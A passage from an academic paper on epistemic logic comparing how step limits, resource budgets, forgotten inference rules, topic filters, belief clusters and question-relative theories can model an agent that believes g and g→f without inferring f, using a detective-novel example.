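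⟨m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ + n⟩Bq

The proof assumes that an inference still holds when premises are added, so that the agent can collect its results without losing any. It also assumes that there is an impossible world for every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences, so that each extended list is a world in the model. If the agent already believes all the premises, the m's are zero and the theorem reduces to ⟨n⟩Bq, which replaces the distribution axiom.

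The sum can be higher than necessary, because it counts shared steps twice. The agent reaches g in two steps and c in one, so the theorem gives four steps for g∧c. Three are enough, because the agent already derives c in reaching g.

### Why a uniform limit is not selective

For the two sentences that matter most in the test example, the sums are exact:

| Sentence | Steps to reach what it follows from | Last step | Total |
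|---|---|---|---|
| f | Two for g, none for g→f | Modus ponens | 3 |
| c∧d | One for c, one for d | Adjunction | 3 |

An agent needs three steps to reach either f or c∧d, so no limit on the total number of steps allows c∧d but excludes f.

An agent with exactly four steps could infer c, d, g and c∧d and then stop, at which point it would meet all three conditions of the test. But it could also have inferred c, g and f with one step left, so [4]¬Bf is false, and the limit does not explain why the agent made the first set of inferences rather than the second. The agent also cannot reason about anything else, because it has used all its steps on the permitted sentences.

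Limiting rounds instead of steps can make the agent pass the test as stated, but the limit excludes conclusions by their depth, whether or not they are forbidden. Suppose that in each round the agent makes every inference its current beliefs allow. It infers c and d in the first round, g and c∧d in the second, and f only in the third, so an agent that stops after two rounds passes. But that agent also misses g∧d, which contains only permitted atoms, and every other conclusion that takes three rounds. If there were a premise a→f, the agent would infer f in the first round.

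Limiting each episode of reasoning, such as the time spent on one question, fails for another reason. If the agent remembers its conclusions, the next episode starts where the last one stopped, so any limit above zero only delays f. For example, an agent with two steps per episode can infer c and g in the first episode and f at the start of the second. If the agent forgets its conclusions after each episode, the limit works like a total limit, and c∧d and f each take three steps.

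In *The effort of reasoning*, Smets and Solaki question counting steps more generally, because it is unclear what determines the number n or what makes reasoning stop after n steps. They respond by assigning each step an amount of effort.

### A price for each step

In Smets and Solaki's logic, the agent has a capacity, which is a list of numbers for resources such as time and memory. A cost function assigns each step an amount of each resource. Three things must hold for ⟨ρ⟩φ, "after applying ρ, φ is true":

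- The agent can afford ρ, so its capacity for every resource is at least the cost of ρ.
- The rule ρ is available, written Aρ. The agent has recognized that ρ preserves truth and is capable of applying it.
- In the model that results from applying ρ, φ is true.

Applying a rule ρ adds its conclusion to the impossible worlds that contain its premises. If this would produce an explicit contradiction at a world, the agent discards that world. The model also reduces the agent's capacity by the amount ρ uses, so the steps the agent can take next depend on which steps it has already taken and in what order.

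Smets and Solaki illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. A girl and a boy both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves. The boy says no. The girl knows that if she were clean, he would not have said no, because he would have realized that he was muddy. To work out that she is muddy, she has to take the contrapositive of this conditional, which is that if he said no, she is not clean, and then apply modus ponens.

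| | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the start | 5 | 7 |
| Cost of turning the conditional around | 5 | 2 |
| Capacity left | 0 | 5 |
| Cost of modus ponens | 2 | 2 |

After the first step she has enough memory for the second but no time. Standard epistemic logic predicts that she will answer the next question correctly, but in this model she does not. Although the numbers are only illustrative, Smets and Solaki make some rules require more resources than others because people in psychological experiments find some harder to apply.

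If modus ponens and adjunction use different amounts of a single resource, an agent can sometimes infer c∧d but not f. Let modus ponens use μ units and adjunction κ. Then c∧d requires 2μ+κ and f requires 3μ. If μ is 3 and κ is 1, these come to 7 and 9, so an agent with a capacity of 8 can reach c∧d but not f. But it cannot believe all four permitted sentences (c, d, g and c∧d) together, because that takes three applications of modus ponens and one of adjunction, which require 3μ+κ, or 10. Any capacity large enough for all four is also large enough to infer f, which requires only 3μ.

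Smets and Solaki suggest that a step should also take more effort if its sentences are more complex. This makes no difference here, because a→c, c→g and g→f are equally complex.

A designer could still single out f, because Smets and Solaki define a "rule" as a particular list of premises with a particular conclusion. The step from g and g→f to f therefore has its own effort value, separate from that of the step from c and c→g to g. If that value exceeds the agent's initial capacity, the agent can never take the step, since capacity only falls. But the number would then ban the step rather than measure its effort, and it is simpler to make the step unavailable.

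### Paying for evidence instead of inference

*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) models the resources an agent needs to obtain evidence. In its logic, Fₐφ means that an agent can obtain evidence for φ with resource a. For example, a robot exploring a network of paths uses battery power as it travels, so its battery limits how far it can go and what it can find out about the network. Resources can also be non-numerical, such as combinations of user roles in a database with access controls.

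Two principles determine the outcome of the test example. Evidence for φ that requires a and evidence for ψ that requires b together provide evidence for φ∧ψ that requires the combination ab. And if φ→ψ is a theorem, then so is Fₐφ → Fₐψ, so a logical consequence requires no more than the sentence it follows from. An agent that can obtain g with a and g→f with b can therefore obtain g∧(g→f) with ab, and since this entails f, it can also obtain f with ab.

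The budget therefore limits observation but not deduction. Majer and colleagues allow that evidence for a tautology may take a lot of resources, and mention hard mathematical proofs. Yet by the second principle, all theorems take the same resources, since each follows from any other, so the logic cannot represent one proof as harder than another.

Suppose that effort adds up and each premise of the test example takes 1 unit. Then f takes 4 units, because the route requiring less effort uses a, a→c, c→g and g→f. The sentence c∧d also takes 4 units, because it needs a, a→c, b and b→d. As with counting steps, assigning the same effort to every premise does not separate f from c∧d.

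Assigning different amounts of effort to the premises works better. Let g→f and (c∧d)→f take 5 units of effort each and the other five premises 1 each. With a limit of 5 units, the agent can obtain any one of the seven premises. It can also obtain c, d, g and c∧d, because these need only the five 1-unit premises, which take 5 units altogether. But f takes at least 8 units, 3 for g and 5 for g→f. So F₅ is true of all eleven required sentences and false of f.

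This agent can obtain each premise but cannot have all seven at once, which would require an effort of 15. Its failure to infer f also depends on its poor memory. If it stores g after working it out, using g again takes no effort, and in the next episode it can put all its available effort into g→f and infer f.

### Shallow and deep cuts

A model can make an inference step unavailable without limiting the agent's resources. Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* separates these two obstacles with an example about cards that have a number on one side and a colour on the other. Alice knows that every card with an even number has a red back. She sees one card with an 8 and another with a brown back. By modus ponens, she can infer that the first card has a red back. By modus tollens, which leads from φ→ψ and ¬ψ to ¬φ, she could infer that the second card's number is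 not even. She may fail to do so because modus tollens takes more effort than she can manage, or because she has never learned the rule.

Solaki adds operators for learning and forgetting. The formula [+ρ]φ means that φ is true after the agent learns ρ, and [−ρ]φ that φ is true after it forgets ρ. As in Smets and Solaki's logic, ρ is a particular step. Forgetting it leaves every other step available:

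[−ρ]Aσ ↔ Aσ, if σ ≠ ρ

This makes it possible to build an agent for the test example. Start with every application of modus ponens and adjunction, and let the agent forget two steps:

- from g and g→f to f
- from c∧d and (c∧d)→f to f

We can call this a shallow cut because it removes only the last step of each route to f. The agent can still infer c, d, g and c∧d, but it can never infer f, however long it reasons. Adjunction produces only conjunctions, so f would have to come from modus ponens and a conditional that ends in f. The agent can't infer any new conditionals, since modus ponens gives it only c, d and g, so the only ones that end in f are g→f and (c∧d)→f. The cut removes both of the steps that would use them.

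The shallow cut thus passes the test, and unlike a budget, it still works after any number of episodes. But it has to come before the agent reaches f, because in Solaki's logic forgetting a step does not remove conclusions the agent has already drawn.

A deep cut removes an earlier step instead. Without the step from a and a→c to c, the agent cannot reach c, and so it cannot reach g, c∧d or f. Removing this one step blocks both routes to f, but it leaves the agent with only d out of the four permitted sentences.

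Whether an agent with a shallow cut counts as competent depends on what counts as one rule. Rasmussen requires that an agent that knows the premises of a valid inference and the relevant rule can infer the conclusion, given enough resources. If the rule is the single step from g and g→f to f, the agent does not know it and so meets the requirement. If the rule is modus ponens, the agent violates the requirement, because it knows the rule and uses it everywhere else. A program can easily have a list of steps with two gaps. It is harder to imagine a person who recognizes modus ponens as a pattern but not in one case, so the shallow cut describes the program better than the novel reader.

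### Routes that a cut misses

The proof that the shallow cut works depends on the agent having only two rules. If the agent also learns to chain conditionals, so that φ→ψ and ψ→χ give φ→χ, it can combine c→g and g→f into c→f and infer f from c. This third route to f, described earlier, uses neither of the forgotten steps. The agent could also chain a→c with c→f to get a→f, and infer f directly from a.

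The result is even worse for the deep cut. By chaining a→c and c→g, the agent gets a→g, from which it infers g and then the forbidden conclusion, f. It still cannot infer c or c∧d, though both are permitted.

The designer could remove the new steps too, but with a richer set of rules there would always be more to remove. If the agent can strengthen the antecedent of a conditional, it can derive (g∧a)→f from g→f, then ((g∧a)∧a)→f, and so on, and each of these conditionals allows another step to f. The designer could instead remove every step that has f as its conclusion. This would also cover steps from premises the agent learns later, such as d→f, but it leaves two gaps.

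The agent can still come within one step of f. If it can weaken the consequent of a conditional, it can derive f∨k and f∨¬k, the two disjunctions about the left-handed butler, from g→f and g without ever concluding f. The ban blocks the last step, from the disjunctions to f, but the two beliefs together imply who the murderer is, so anyone who hears both can infer it.

The agent can also infer consequences of f without inferring f itself. Suppose it believes f→h, where h is "the nephew is innocent". With only modus ponens and adjunction, it needs f to infer h, so the shallow cut also prevents it from inferring h. But once it can chain conditionals, it gets g→h from g→f and f→h, and then infers h from g. The novel reader could bet on the nephew's innocence without having concluded that the gardener is guilty.

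Removing steps according to their premises is more reliable. Suppose the agent believes g→f and (c∧d)→f but has no step that takes either as a premise. It then reasons only from the other five premises, which are all true at any world where f is false and the other five atoms are true. Sound rules preserve truth, so whatever sound rules the agent learns for those five premises, it can infer only sentences that are true at every such world. It therefore cannot infer f, ¬¬f, f∧a or c→f. It also cannot infer f∨k or f∨¬k, since k can be either true or false at such a world.

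| Steps removed | With modus ponens and adjunction, the agent reaches | If it can also chain conditionals, it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The two last steps to f | c, d, g, c∧d | c, d, g, c∧d, f |
| The step from a and a→c to c | d | d, g, f |
| Every step that concludes f | c, d, g, c∧d | c, d, g, c∧d, c→f, a→f |
| Every step that uses g→f or (c∧d)→f | c, d, g, c∧d | c, d, g, c∧d |

The drawback is that the agent can repeat the two conditionals but not use them. If it learned from someone else that the gardener is not the murderer, it could not infer that he told the truth about his evening. Explicit beliefs are supposed to be beliefs the agent can use, so it is doubtful whether the agent explicitly believes these two premises. If it later learns d→f, the designer has to make that conditional unusable as well.

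With the shallow cut, the agent can use g→f in more ways, and each additional use may give it another way to derive f. The designer has to choose how much of the premise's usefulness to give up, and finding all the derivations in advance may take a lot of computation.

### Being unable and holding back

An agent that does not believe f may be unable to infer it, or may be able to infer it but not have done so. Awareness logic describes these two cases in the same way. Most of the logics of reasoning distinguish them, because they represent what the agent could come to believe as well as what it believes.

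Mai (2023), in *Realizing impossibilities*, expresses ability in another way. In his logic, an agent that realizes ψ discards all the impossible worlds where ψ is not true, and [ψ]φ means that φ is true after every realization of ψ. For sentences that do not mention knowledge or realization, he proves that

K(φ→ψ) → (Kφ → [ψ]Kψ)

The agent may not know ψ, but it is in a position to know it. In the test example, this makes [f]Kf true of every agent that knows g and g→f. An agent is likewise in a position to know any consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation, because the consequence is already true at all the accessible possible worlds, and realizing it removes the impossible worlds where it is not true. The logic therefore cannot represent an agent that knows g and g→f but cannot infer f.

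Let ρ be the step from g and g→f to f. For an agent that believes both premises, the logics compare as follows.

| Logic | Able to infer f, but has not | Unable to infer f |
|---|---|---|
| Konolige | Not expressible | f is not in the closed belief set |
| Duc | ¬Kf ∧ ⟨F⟩Kf | Ruled out by the axioms |
| Bjerring and Skipper | ¬Bf ∧ ⟨n⟩Bf | ¬⟨n⟩Bf for every n, if R lacks the necessary steps |
| Smets and Solaki | ¬Kf ∧ ⟨ρ⟩Kf | ρ is unavailable or too expensive, and so is every other route |
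| Mai | ¬Kf ∧ [f]Kf | Ruled out by the truth conditions |

Only in Duc's language would a single sentence, ¬⟨F⟩Kf, mean that no course of reasoning leads to f, but his axioms make it false of any agent that knows g and g→f. Bjerring and Skipper need a separate sentence for every number of steps n. Smets and Solaki need one for every sequence of steps, but they can also express why the agent fails. If ρ is available but requires more capacity than the agent has, Aρ and ¬⟨ρ⟩Kf are both true, and an agent with more capacity would infer f. If ρ is unavailable, extra capacity makes no difference.

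The agent can also know that it has this inability. Solaki's language contains formulas such as K¬Aρ, "the agent knows that ρ is not available to it". However, a description of ρ has to mention its premises and conclusion. An agent that believes g and g→f, and knows that it lacks the step from them to f, therefore knows almost everything that removing the step was meant to hide, at least if it also knows that the step is valid.

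None of these logics can express that an agent holds back from an inference. Suppose one reader is about to infer f when the telephone rings, and another has decided not to find out before the last chapter. Neither knows f, and both could infer it in one step, so ¬Kf ∧ ⟨ρ⟩Kf is true of both. But the first reader will infer f after the call, while the second will wait. To express this difference, a logic would have to distinguish the inferences an agent can make from those it will make. A logic by Ågotnes comes close. As Rasmussen describes it, an agent that knows a rule and the relevant premises may choose to derive the conclusion. But the logic takes this choice as an input and does not explain why an agent would choose g and not f.

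Inability gives the stronger guarantee, since no later decision by the agent can produce f while the cut holds. An agent that holds back still grasps modus ponens, but it has to keep holding back for as long as it believes g and g→f. It must also recognize the step it is avoiding. If it checks whether each inference would yield f, it has to work out that f follows from its beliefs, and then it effectively has the conclusion. The novel reader can avoid this by using a coarser rule and turning to something else whenever she starts to think about who the murderer is, but she may then also miss some harmless conclusions about the gardener.

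## Full reasoning inside a topic or a cluster of beliefs

An agent can have every rule of classical logic and still miss conclusions if something limits which premises it can combine or which conclusions it can consider. In topic-sensitive logics, an agent knows the consequences of its knowledge only if they stay on topic. In the logic of local reasoning, an agent's beliefs form separate clusters, and it draws every conclusion that follows from any single cluster. In question-relative theories, beliefs are answers to questions, and the agent reasons fully about each question it takes up. All three allow full reasoning within a region, as selective non-inference requires. To pass the test, they must also exclude f from the region while keeping the two premises that contain it.

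### Content as truth conditions plus topic

"2+2=4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true at every possible world, but one is about numbers and the other about triangles. Stephen Yablo built a theory of content on such differences in *Aboutness* (2014), and Francesco Berto, Peter Hawke and Aybüke Özgün have since developed logics of knowledge along the same lines. In these logics, a sentence's content consists of its truth conditions and its topic. One content includes another if it entails the other and covers its topic. Knowing a content involves knowing every content it includes, so anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late already knows that Jones is late.

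Logical connectives add no topic. "Snow is white" and "snow is not white" are both about whether snow is white, and φ∧ψ, φ∨ψ and φ→ψ all have the same topic, which combines the topics of φ and ψ.

Hawke and colleagues apply this idea to an agent with several frames of mind. Each frame i has a set of worlds that the agent's knowledge in that frame leaves open, and a topic t(i). The agent knows φ in frame i if and only if:

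- φ is true at every world that the frame leaves open, and
- the topic of φ is part of t(i).

The agent knows φ, without qualification, if it knows φ in at least one frame.

In *Topics of Thought* (2022), Berto uses a body of information where Hawke and colleagues use a frame. Given information p, the agent is in a position to know q if q is true at every world that p leaves open to the agent and the topic of q is part of the topic of p. Additional information can remove a conclusion, because different information can leave different worlds open. Bjerring and Skipper illustrate this in *Hyperintensionality and Topicality* with Berto's version of the logic for imagination. Someone who supposes that Birdy has wings may imagine that Birdy flies, but not if they also suppose that Birdy is a penguin.

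The two logics give the same results for inferences from one premise but different results for inferences from two. In the table, Berto's agent has the same information throughout.

| Inference | Berto | Hawke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| From nothing to a logical truth | Fails | Fails |
| From φ∧ψ to φ | Holds | Holds |
| From φ to φ∨ψ | Fails | Fails |
| From φ to a sentence ψ that it entails | Holds if ψ adds no topic | Holds if ψ adds no topic |
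| From φ and ψ to φ∧ψ | Holds | Holds within one frame |
| From φ and φ→ψ to ψ | Holds | Holds within one frame |

The third row fails because ψ can bring in a new topic. William III could know that France would go to war without knowing that it would either go to war or develop a nuclear arsenal. The last row fails across frames because people do not always put together what they know. In an example from Hawke and colleagues, Jones knows that Mary's home is in New York and Fred's is in Boston, and he knows which city lies further north, but he does not realize that Mary would have to go north to see Fred.

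### A topic filter on the test example

Within a single frame, an agent that knows g and g→f also knows f:

1. Both g and g→f are true at every world that the frame leaves open, so f is too.
2. The agent knows g→f in this frame, so the topic of g→f is part of the frame's topic.
3. The topic of f is part of the topic of g→f, because connectives add no topic. It is therefore part of the frame's topic as well.
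4. The agent meets both conditions for knowing f.

The proof also works in Berto's logic if the agent knows both premises relative to the same information. A designer could exclude f only by narrowing the topic until it no longer covered f, and the agent would then also lose g→f and (c∧d)→f. The agent would keep five premises and all four permitted sentences, as under atom-generated awareness.

The loss can be even greater, because a sentence's topic is what it is about, not the words it contains. On one theory that Hawke and colleagues mention, a sentence's topic is the set of objects and properties it mentions. In the detective novel, c is partly about the gardener, d is partly about the murderer, and f says that the gardener is the murderer. Unless identity counts as a further topic, anyone who knows c∧d already has the topic of f, so a filter that excludes f must also exclude c or d.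 On theories that treat topics more like situations, c∧d need not cover the topic of f.

The filter is also easy to undo. Suppose the designer lets all seven premises determine which worlds are open but gives the frame only the topics of a, b, c, d and g. Since f is true at every open world, only the narrow topic keeps the agent from knowing it. Now the agent learns that the gardener either is or is not the murderer. This rules out no worlds, but it adds the topic of f to the frame. If the agent loses no information, it now knows that the gardener is the murderer.

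### Whether closure within a topic is too strong

In *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, Rossi and Rosenkranz find the same fault in ordinary cases. Their example is a trefoil knot called Shapy. Every trefoil knot is chiral, meaning that no combination of rotations and shifts turns it into its mirror image, but knowing this takes some topology or an expert's word. Topic-sensitive logics correctly allow an agent to know that Shapy is a trefoil knot without knowing that it is chiral, because "Shapy is a trefoil knot" is not about chirality.

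Suppose instead that the agent knows only that Shapy is a trefoil knot *or* chiral. Shapy is chiral at every possible world where this is true, and the disjunction covers the topic of chirality. The agent therefore knows that Shapy is chiral. It reaches a stronger conclusion than before from a weaker starting claim, without learning any topology.

Hawke and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in their own logic. If Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) is a necessary truth, their logic implies that anyone who knows that the conjecture is either true or false also knows that it is true. They consider several replies.

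One reply, from Robert Stalnaker, is that the agent knows the content but does not recognize it in that sentence. Hawke and colleagues accept this for "roses are red" with a thousand negation signs before it, but not for Goldbach's conjecture. Bjerring and Skipper doubt that it works even for sentences of propositional logic. A student with basic training knows what each connective means but may still be unable to see that a very complicated sentence is equivalent to a simple one. Stalnaker would add that the student's knowledge of the connectives may lie in different fragments of her mind, but Bjerring and Skipper think Berto would need to work out the details before relying on this.

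Another reply is that knowledge of a conjunction may be spread over several frames. This could explain why someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic, and knows that Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, need not know the conjecture even if it follows from the axioms. Rossi and Rosenkranz point out that this reply does not help with the Shapy case, because the agent knows a disjunction, and knows it within a single frame.

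The most promising reply adds impossible worlds where Shapy is a trefoil knot but not chiral. If such a world is compatible with what the agent knows, the agent can know the disjunction without knowing the conclusion. Rossi and Rosenkranz accept that this works technically but object that nothing in the theory determines which impossible worlds to include. A modeller who adds one whenever the agent would otherwise know too much is working backwards from the desired result. The same problem arises for f. World t in the earlier impossible-worlds model, where g and g→f are true but f is not, keeps f out of the agent's knowledge, but the modeller has to stipulate that world.

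Bjerring and Skipper also think that Berto should not accept closure under known implication. One reason to reject closure under entailment is to answer the sceptic. Having hands entails not being a brain in a vat, yet Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick held that a person can know the first without being able to know the second. The person can presumably know the conditional "if I have hands, I am not a brain in a vat", so the same reason counts against closure under known implication. Berto could reply that this conditional is a purely conceptual truth, which ordinary evidence about hands does not support. It sounds odd to say that someone knows that 2+2=4 on the basis of news about a grandmother's health. Bjerring and Skipper answer that it sounds odd only because it suggests that the news was necessary.

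The hands example has the same form as g, g→f and f, but it isn't selective non-inference. People who know that they have hands usually also *believe* that they are not brains in vats. If Dretske and Nozick are right, these people have drawn the conclusion but do not know it. The test example requires an agent that does not believe the conclusion.

Bjerring and Skipper's last objection is that people may not know when two sentences share a topic. "Cicero was a great orator" and "Tully was a great orator" are about the same man and have the same truth conditions, so in Berto's logic anyone who believes one believes the other. But someone who doesn't know that Cicero was also called Tully might believe only the first. Bjerring and Skipper suggest that topics might have to depend on what the agent knows.

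### The logic of local reasoning

The logic of Hawke and colleagues can pass the test if g and g→f lie in different frames of mind. The topics then don't contribute to the result, so the effect of dividing an agent's beliefs is easier to see in a logic without topics. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* contains such a logic, in which an agent is a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs.

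Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, give the example of a politician who believes in a balanced budget in one frame of mind and in a large increase in spending in another. Their models assign to each world s a collection C(s) of sets of worlds. Each set T in the collection represents one cluster and contains the worlds the agent considers possible in that frame of mind. The truth condition for belief is then:

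Bφ is true at s if and only if there is a set T in C(s) such that φ is true at every world in T.

If C(s) always contains just one set, this is the standard truth condition. With several sets, the agent believes whatever is true throughout at least one of them. It can therefore believe p and also believe ¬p. As long as no set is empty, it cannot believe p∧¬p, since that would have to be true throughout a single set.

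The agent is logically omniscient within each cluster, so it believes every valid sentence and every consequence of any single belief. These two principles, added to propositional logic, give a complete axiomatization. Adjunction and closure under known implication both fail, because the two premises may lie in different clusters. Losing adjunction also makes it easier to test whether a sentence has a model. The problem is NP-complete for any number of agents, whereas in the standard theory it is PSPACE-complete with more than one agent and no conditions on accessibility.

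### Two clusters for the test example

One cluster can contain the two conditionals that end in f, and another can contain the other five premises. Of the 64 combinations of truth values, each cluster leaves open the ones that make all its premises true.

| | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | a, b, a→c, b→d, c→g | g→f, (c∧d)→f |
| Combinations left open | 2 | 44 |
| Permitted sentences it implies | c, d, g, c∧d | None |
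| Does it imply f? | No | No |

The first cluster leaves open two combinations. In both, a, b, c, d and g are true, and they differ only in whether f is true. The second cluster leaves open all 32 combinations where f is true, and 12 where f and g are false and c and d are not both true. The agent therefore believes all seven premises and all four permitted sentences, but not f.

The agent still believes f implicitly. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* defines implicit belief, roughly, as what results from pooling the information in all the clusters. The only combination that both clusters leave open is the one where every proposition is true, including f. So the model meets all three conditions of the test.

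It also meets the stricter version of the third condition. Neither cluster implies ¬¬f, f∧a or c→f. Neither cluster implies f∨k or f∨¬k, the disjunctions about the left-handed butler, because each allows f to be false whether or not the butler is left-handed. If the reader also believes f→h, where h is "the nephew is innocent", she does not infer h, whichever cluster contains f→h.

The agent can use the two conditionals more freely than in the earlier models that met this stricter condition. The second cluster is closed under classical logic, so the agent can infer ¬f→¬g from g→f. If it learns in that cluster that the gardener is not the murderer, it can conclude that he told the truth about his evening. But the first cluster still contains the belief that he lied. This illustrates Hoek's objection that separate fragments do not constrain one another, and here the contradiction results directly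 from the division that stops the agent from inferring f.

Other divisions pass the basic test but do less to block f. A premise can belong to more than one cluster, so one cluster could contain a, b, a→c, b→d and g→f, and the other a, a→c, c→g and (c∧d)→f. The first gives c, d and c∧d, the second gives g, and neither gives f. But the agent can no longer infer g∧d, which contains only permitted atoms, and the second cluster implies d→f, from which f follows in one step given d.

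### New premises and lost conclusions

A designer who wants to add premises needs a rule for sorting them. The obvious rule is to put every sentence that mentions f in the second cluster and all others in the first. As long as the first cluster is consistent, it cannot imply f, because switching f from true to false affects none of its sentences. The conditional d→f, which caused trouble for earlier models, goes into the second cluster, where it does no harm.

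The second cluster has no such guarantee. If the agent learns both k→f and ¬k→f, the sorting rule puts them together and they imply f. The designer therefore has to test after each addition whether the cluster's sentences could all be true while f is false. This is an ordinary satisfiability problem, which programs often solve quickly but may take very long to solve in the worst case.

The rule also removes some harmless conclusions. Suppose the maid has given notice, and the reader believes that if the gardener is the murderer or the maid has given notice, the house will need a new servant. The house will need a new servant whoever the murderer is. But the conditional mentions f and is in the second cluster, while the fact about the maid is in the first, so the reader never draws the conclusion. The designer could safely move this conditional to the first cluster, but would have to check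 each such premise individually.

Adjunction fails across the clusters too. The agent believes g and believes g→f, but does not believe g∧(g→f). It could sincerely assert each part but not the conjunction. Hawke and colleagues suggest that we could avoid this awkward result by saying that an agent knows a conjunction if it knows each part in some frame or other. This changes how we describe the agent but not what it can infer, so it still does not believe f.

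### What happens when the clusters meet

The design works only while the clusters stay separate. Fagin and colleagues note that closure under known implication returns if there is always some frame of mind in which the agent combines what it knows in the others. In the test example, the agent would believe f if any single cluster contained both g and g→f.

Hawke and colleagues argue that merging two frames of mind can destroy knowledge instead of yielding the conclusion. In their example, Mary knows in one frame of mind, from careful checking, that her tax return contains no mistake. In another, she knows that her very reliable accountant has reported a mistake, and that if there is no mistake, any report of one is wrong. When she puts these together, she may reasonably stop believing that the return is correct instead of concluding that the accountant is wrong.

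When the novel reader considers g and g→f together, she might likewise decide that lying about one's evening is poor evidence of murder and give up g→f. Selective non-inference ends whether she gives up a premise or accepts the forbidden conclusion f.

Self-knowledge can bring about the merger without any new evidence. Suppose that the second cluster includes true beliefs about what the agent believes, and that the agent trusts its own beliefs:

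1. In the second cluster, the agent believes that it believes g.
2. In the same cluster, it believes that if it believes g, then g is true.
3. The cluster is closed under logic, so it contains g.
4. It also contains g→f, so it contains f.

To prevent this, the agent must either be unaware in the second cluster that it believes g, or refuse to rely on that belief. A reader who refused would have to think, "I believe that the gardener lied, but I have no view on whether he did."

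Fagin and colleagues call agents of the first kind narrow-minded. In each frame of mind, a narrow-minded agent believes that this frame is the only one it has. It therefore believes that it is consistent, even if it isn't, and that it draws every conclusion that follows by modus ponens. In the first cluster of the test example, such an agent avoids inferring f, but only because it wrongly believes that it does not believe g→f.

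### Beliefs as answers to questions

Question-relative theories of belief replace clusters with questions. A question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer, and a partial answer covers several cells. In the philosopher Seth Yalcin's theory, as Hawke and colleagues summarize it, a belief state contains answers to some questions but not others. An agent believes a proposition if it is a complete or partial answer to a question the agent has answered and follows from the agent's answer to that question.

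Hawke and colleagues raise two difficulties. A necessary truth covers all the cells of any question, so it counts as a partial answer to every question, and the agent therefore believes every necessary truth. The agent can also believe a conjunction without believing its parts. If the only question it considers is whether Mary arrived both late and dishevelled, it can believe that she did without believing that she arrived late.

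Hoek connects the questions with one another, so that beliefs are neither fully integrated nor in isolated compartments. *Idle Questions*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, sets out Hoek's two main requirements, which use the idea that one question can be part of another. A question is part of a larger one if every complete answer to the larger question settles it. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?"

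- If an agent believes an answer to a question, it also believes whatever that answer implies about any part of the question.
- If it has beliefs about a question and about a part of that question, it combines them into a single belief about the larger question.

This theory passes the test. Suppose the largest question the novel reader considers is "Which of a, b, c, d and g are true?", which has 32 complete answers, and her answer is "all of them". By the first requirement, she believes five premises and the four permitted sentences. She believes g→f only as an answer to "Is g→f true?", and (c∧d)→f only as an answer to "Is (c∧d)→f true?". Neither of these questions is part of the large one or has it as a part, so the second requirement does not combine her answers.

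The reader can even wonder whether the gardener did it without inferring the answer. The question "Is f true?" has neither "Is g true?" nor "Is g→f true?" as a part, so it does not bring her beliefs in g and g→f together. This is an advantage over the topic filter, under which she infers f as soon as the subject comes up.

A slightly larger question is enough to produce f. Suppose she asks herself, "Did the gardener lie, and is he the murderer?" This question has four complete answers, and she only needs to believe that one of them is right.

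1. "Is g true?" is part of the new question, so she combines her belief in g with it.
2. Every complete answer also settles whether g→f is true, so she adds her belief in g→f. Only one answer remains, that he lied and is the murderer.
3. "Is f true?" is another part of the question, so she believes f.

Hoek's theory also connects questions with decisions. A decision raises a question if each complete answer to the question determines how good every option would be. A bet on the gardener's guilt raises only the question whether f is true, so the reader would not bet as though she knew the answer. But a detective who has to decide whether to accuse the gardener of lying, of murder, of both or of neither may face the larger question. If the detective has the same beliefs as the reader and considers that question, he will infer f.

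### Gaps inside a question

Kipper and colleagues object that Hoek's requirements are still too strong. Suppose Chip knows that the security code on his debit card is 107, and gives it correctly whenever someone asks. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime. Hoek's first requirement therefore implies that Chip believes the code is prime, and even that it is the 28th prime. Hoek could reply that Chip doesn't really believe the code is 107 unless he also believes these things, but by that standard people would believe very little.

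Their other counterexample uses one of Hoek's own cases. Juliet recognizes Romeo's telephone number from its last four digits on a smudged note, but when she tries to call him from a phone booth, she remembers only the first six. Hoek attributes this to her facing different questions at home and in the booth. Kipper and colleagues point out that in the booth she has a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?", and that whether the number ends in those four digits is part of this question. The second requirement therefore implies that she should combine the two beliefs and dial the whole number.

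Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal add in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* that the size of a question is a poor measure of how hard it is to answer. Specifying a chess position takes about 133 bits, while saying whether it allows a forced checkmate takes one. Yet a player can see the position at a glance and still be unable to work out whether it allows a forced checkmate.

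These are good objections to a theory of how people think. They matter less for selective non-inference, where the agent is supposed to draw every conclusion in the permitted region, however difficult. But the example of Juliet shows a limit that also applies to clusters and topics. These theories allow an agent to leave beliefs from different regions uncombined, but not beliefs within the same region, so they cannot describe a reader who considers g and g→f together, as parts of one question, and still does not conclude f.

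Kipper and colleagues propose an alternative that can describe her. On their account, believing a sentence means having a procedure that leads one to act on its information, usually quickly, in the circumstances that normally go with that belief. Different sentences go with different circumstances, so a procedure that works for g and g→f may not work for f, even when all three come up together. No closure principle then requires the agent to believe f, but none guarantees that she believes c, d or g either.

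Any such guarantee has to come from the procedures. Kipper and colleagues observe that people who can tell that 294 is divisible by 6 usually also know that it is divisible by 2, because the usual method includes checking for this. Someone who had memorized the multiples of 6 might not know it. Similarly, we would expect a reader who reaches c and g by a general method of applying conditionals to reach f the same way, unless the method makes an exception for f.

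## Giving up premises: belief contraction and forgetting a vocabulary

Most of the systems so far let the agent keep its premises and restrict what it infers from them. Belief contraction and forgetting instead keep full deductive closure and remove premises until f no longer follows. Contraction is given a sentence the agent has to stop believing, while forgetting is given a word it has to stop using. Both show how much an agent can keep believing while reasoning perfectly. Although neither is selective non-inference, this gives a standard for judging the systems that restrict inference.

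### Contracting by a conclusion

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard theory of contraction in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), and logicians call it the AGM theory after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a deductively closed set K. To contract K by f is to give up f and as little else as possible. Deleting the sentence f is not enough, because the other beliefs still imply it. The AGM construction therefore has three steps:

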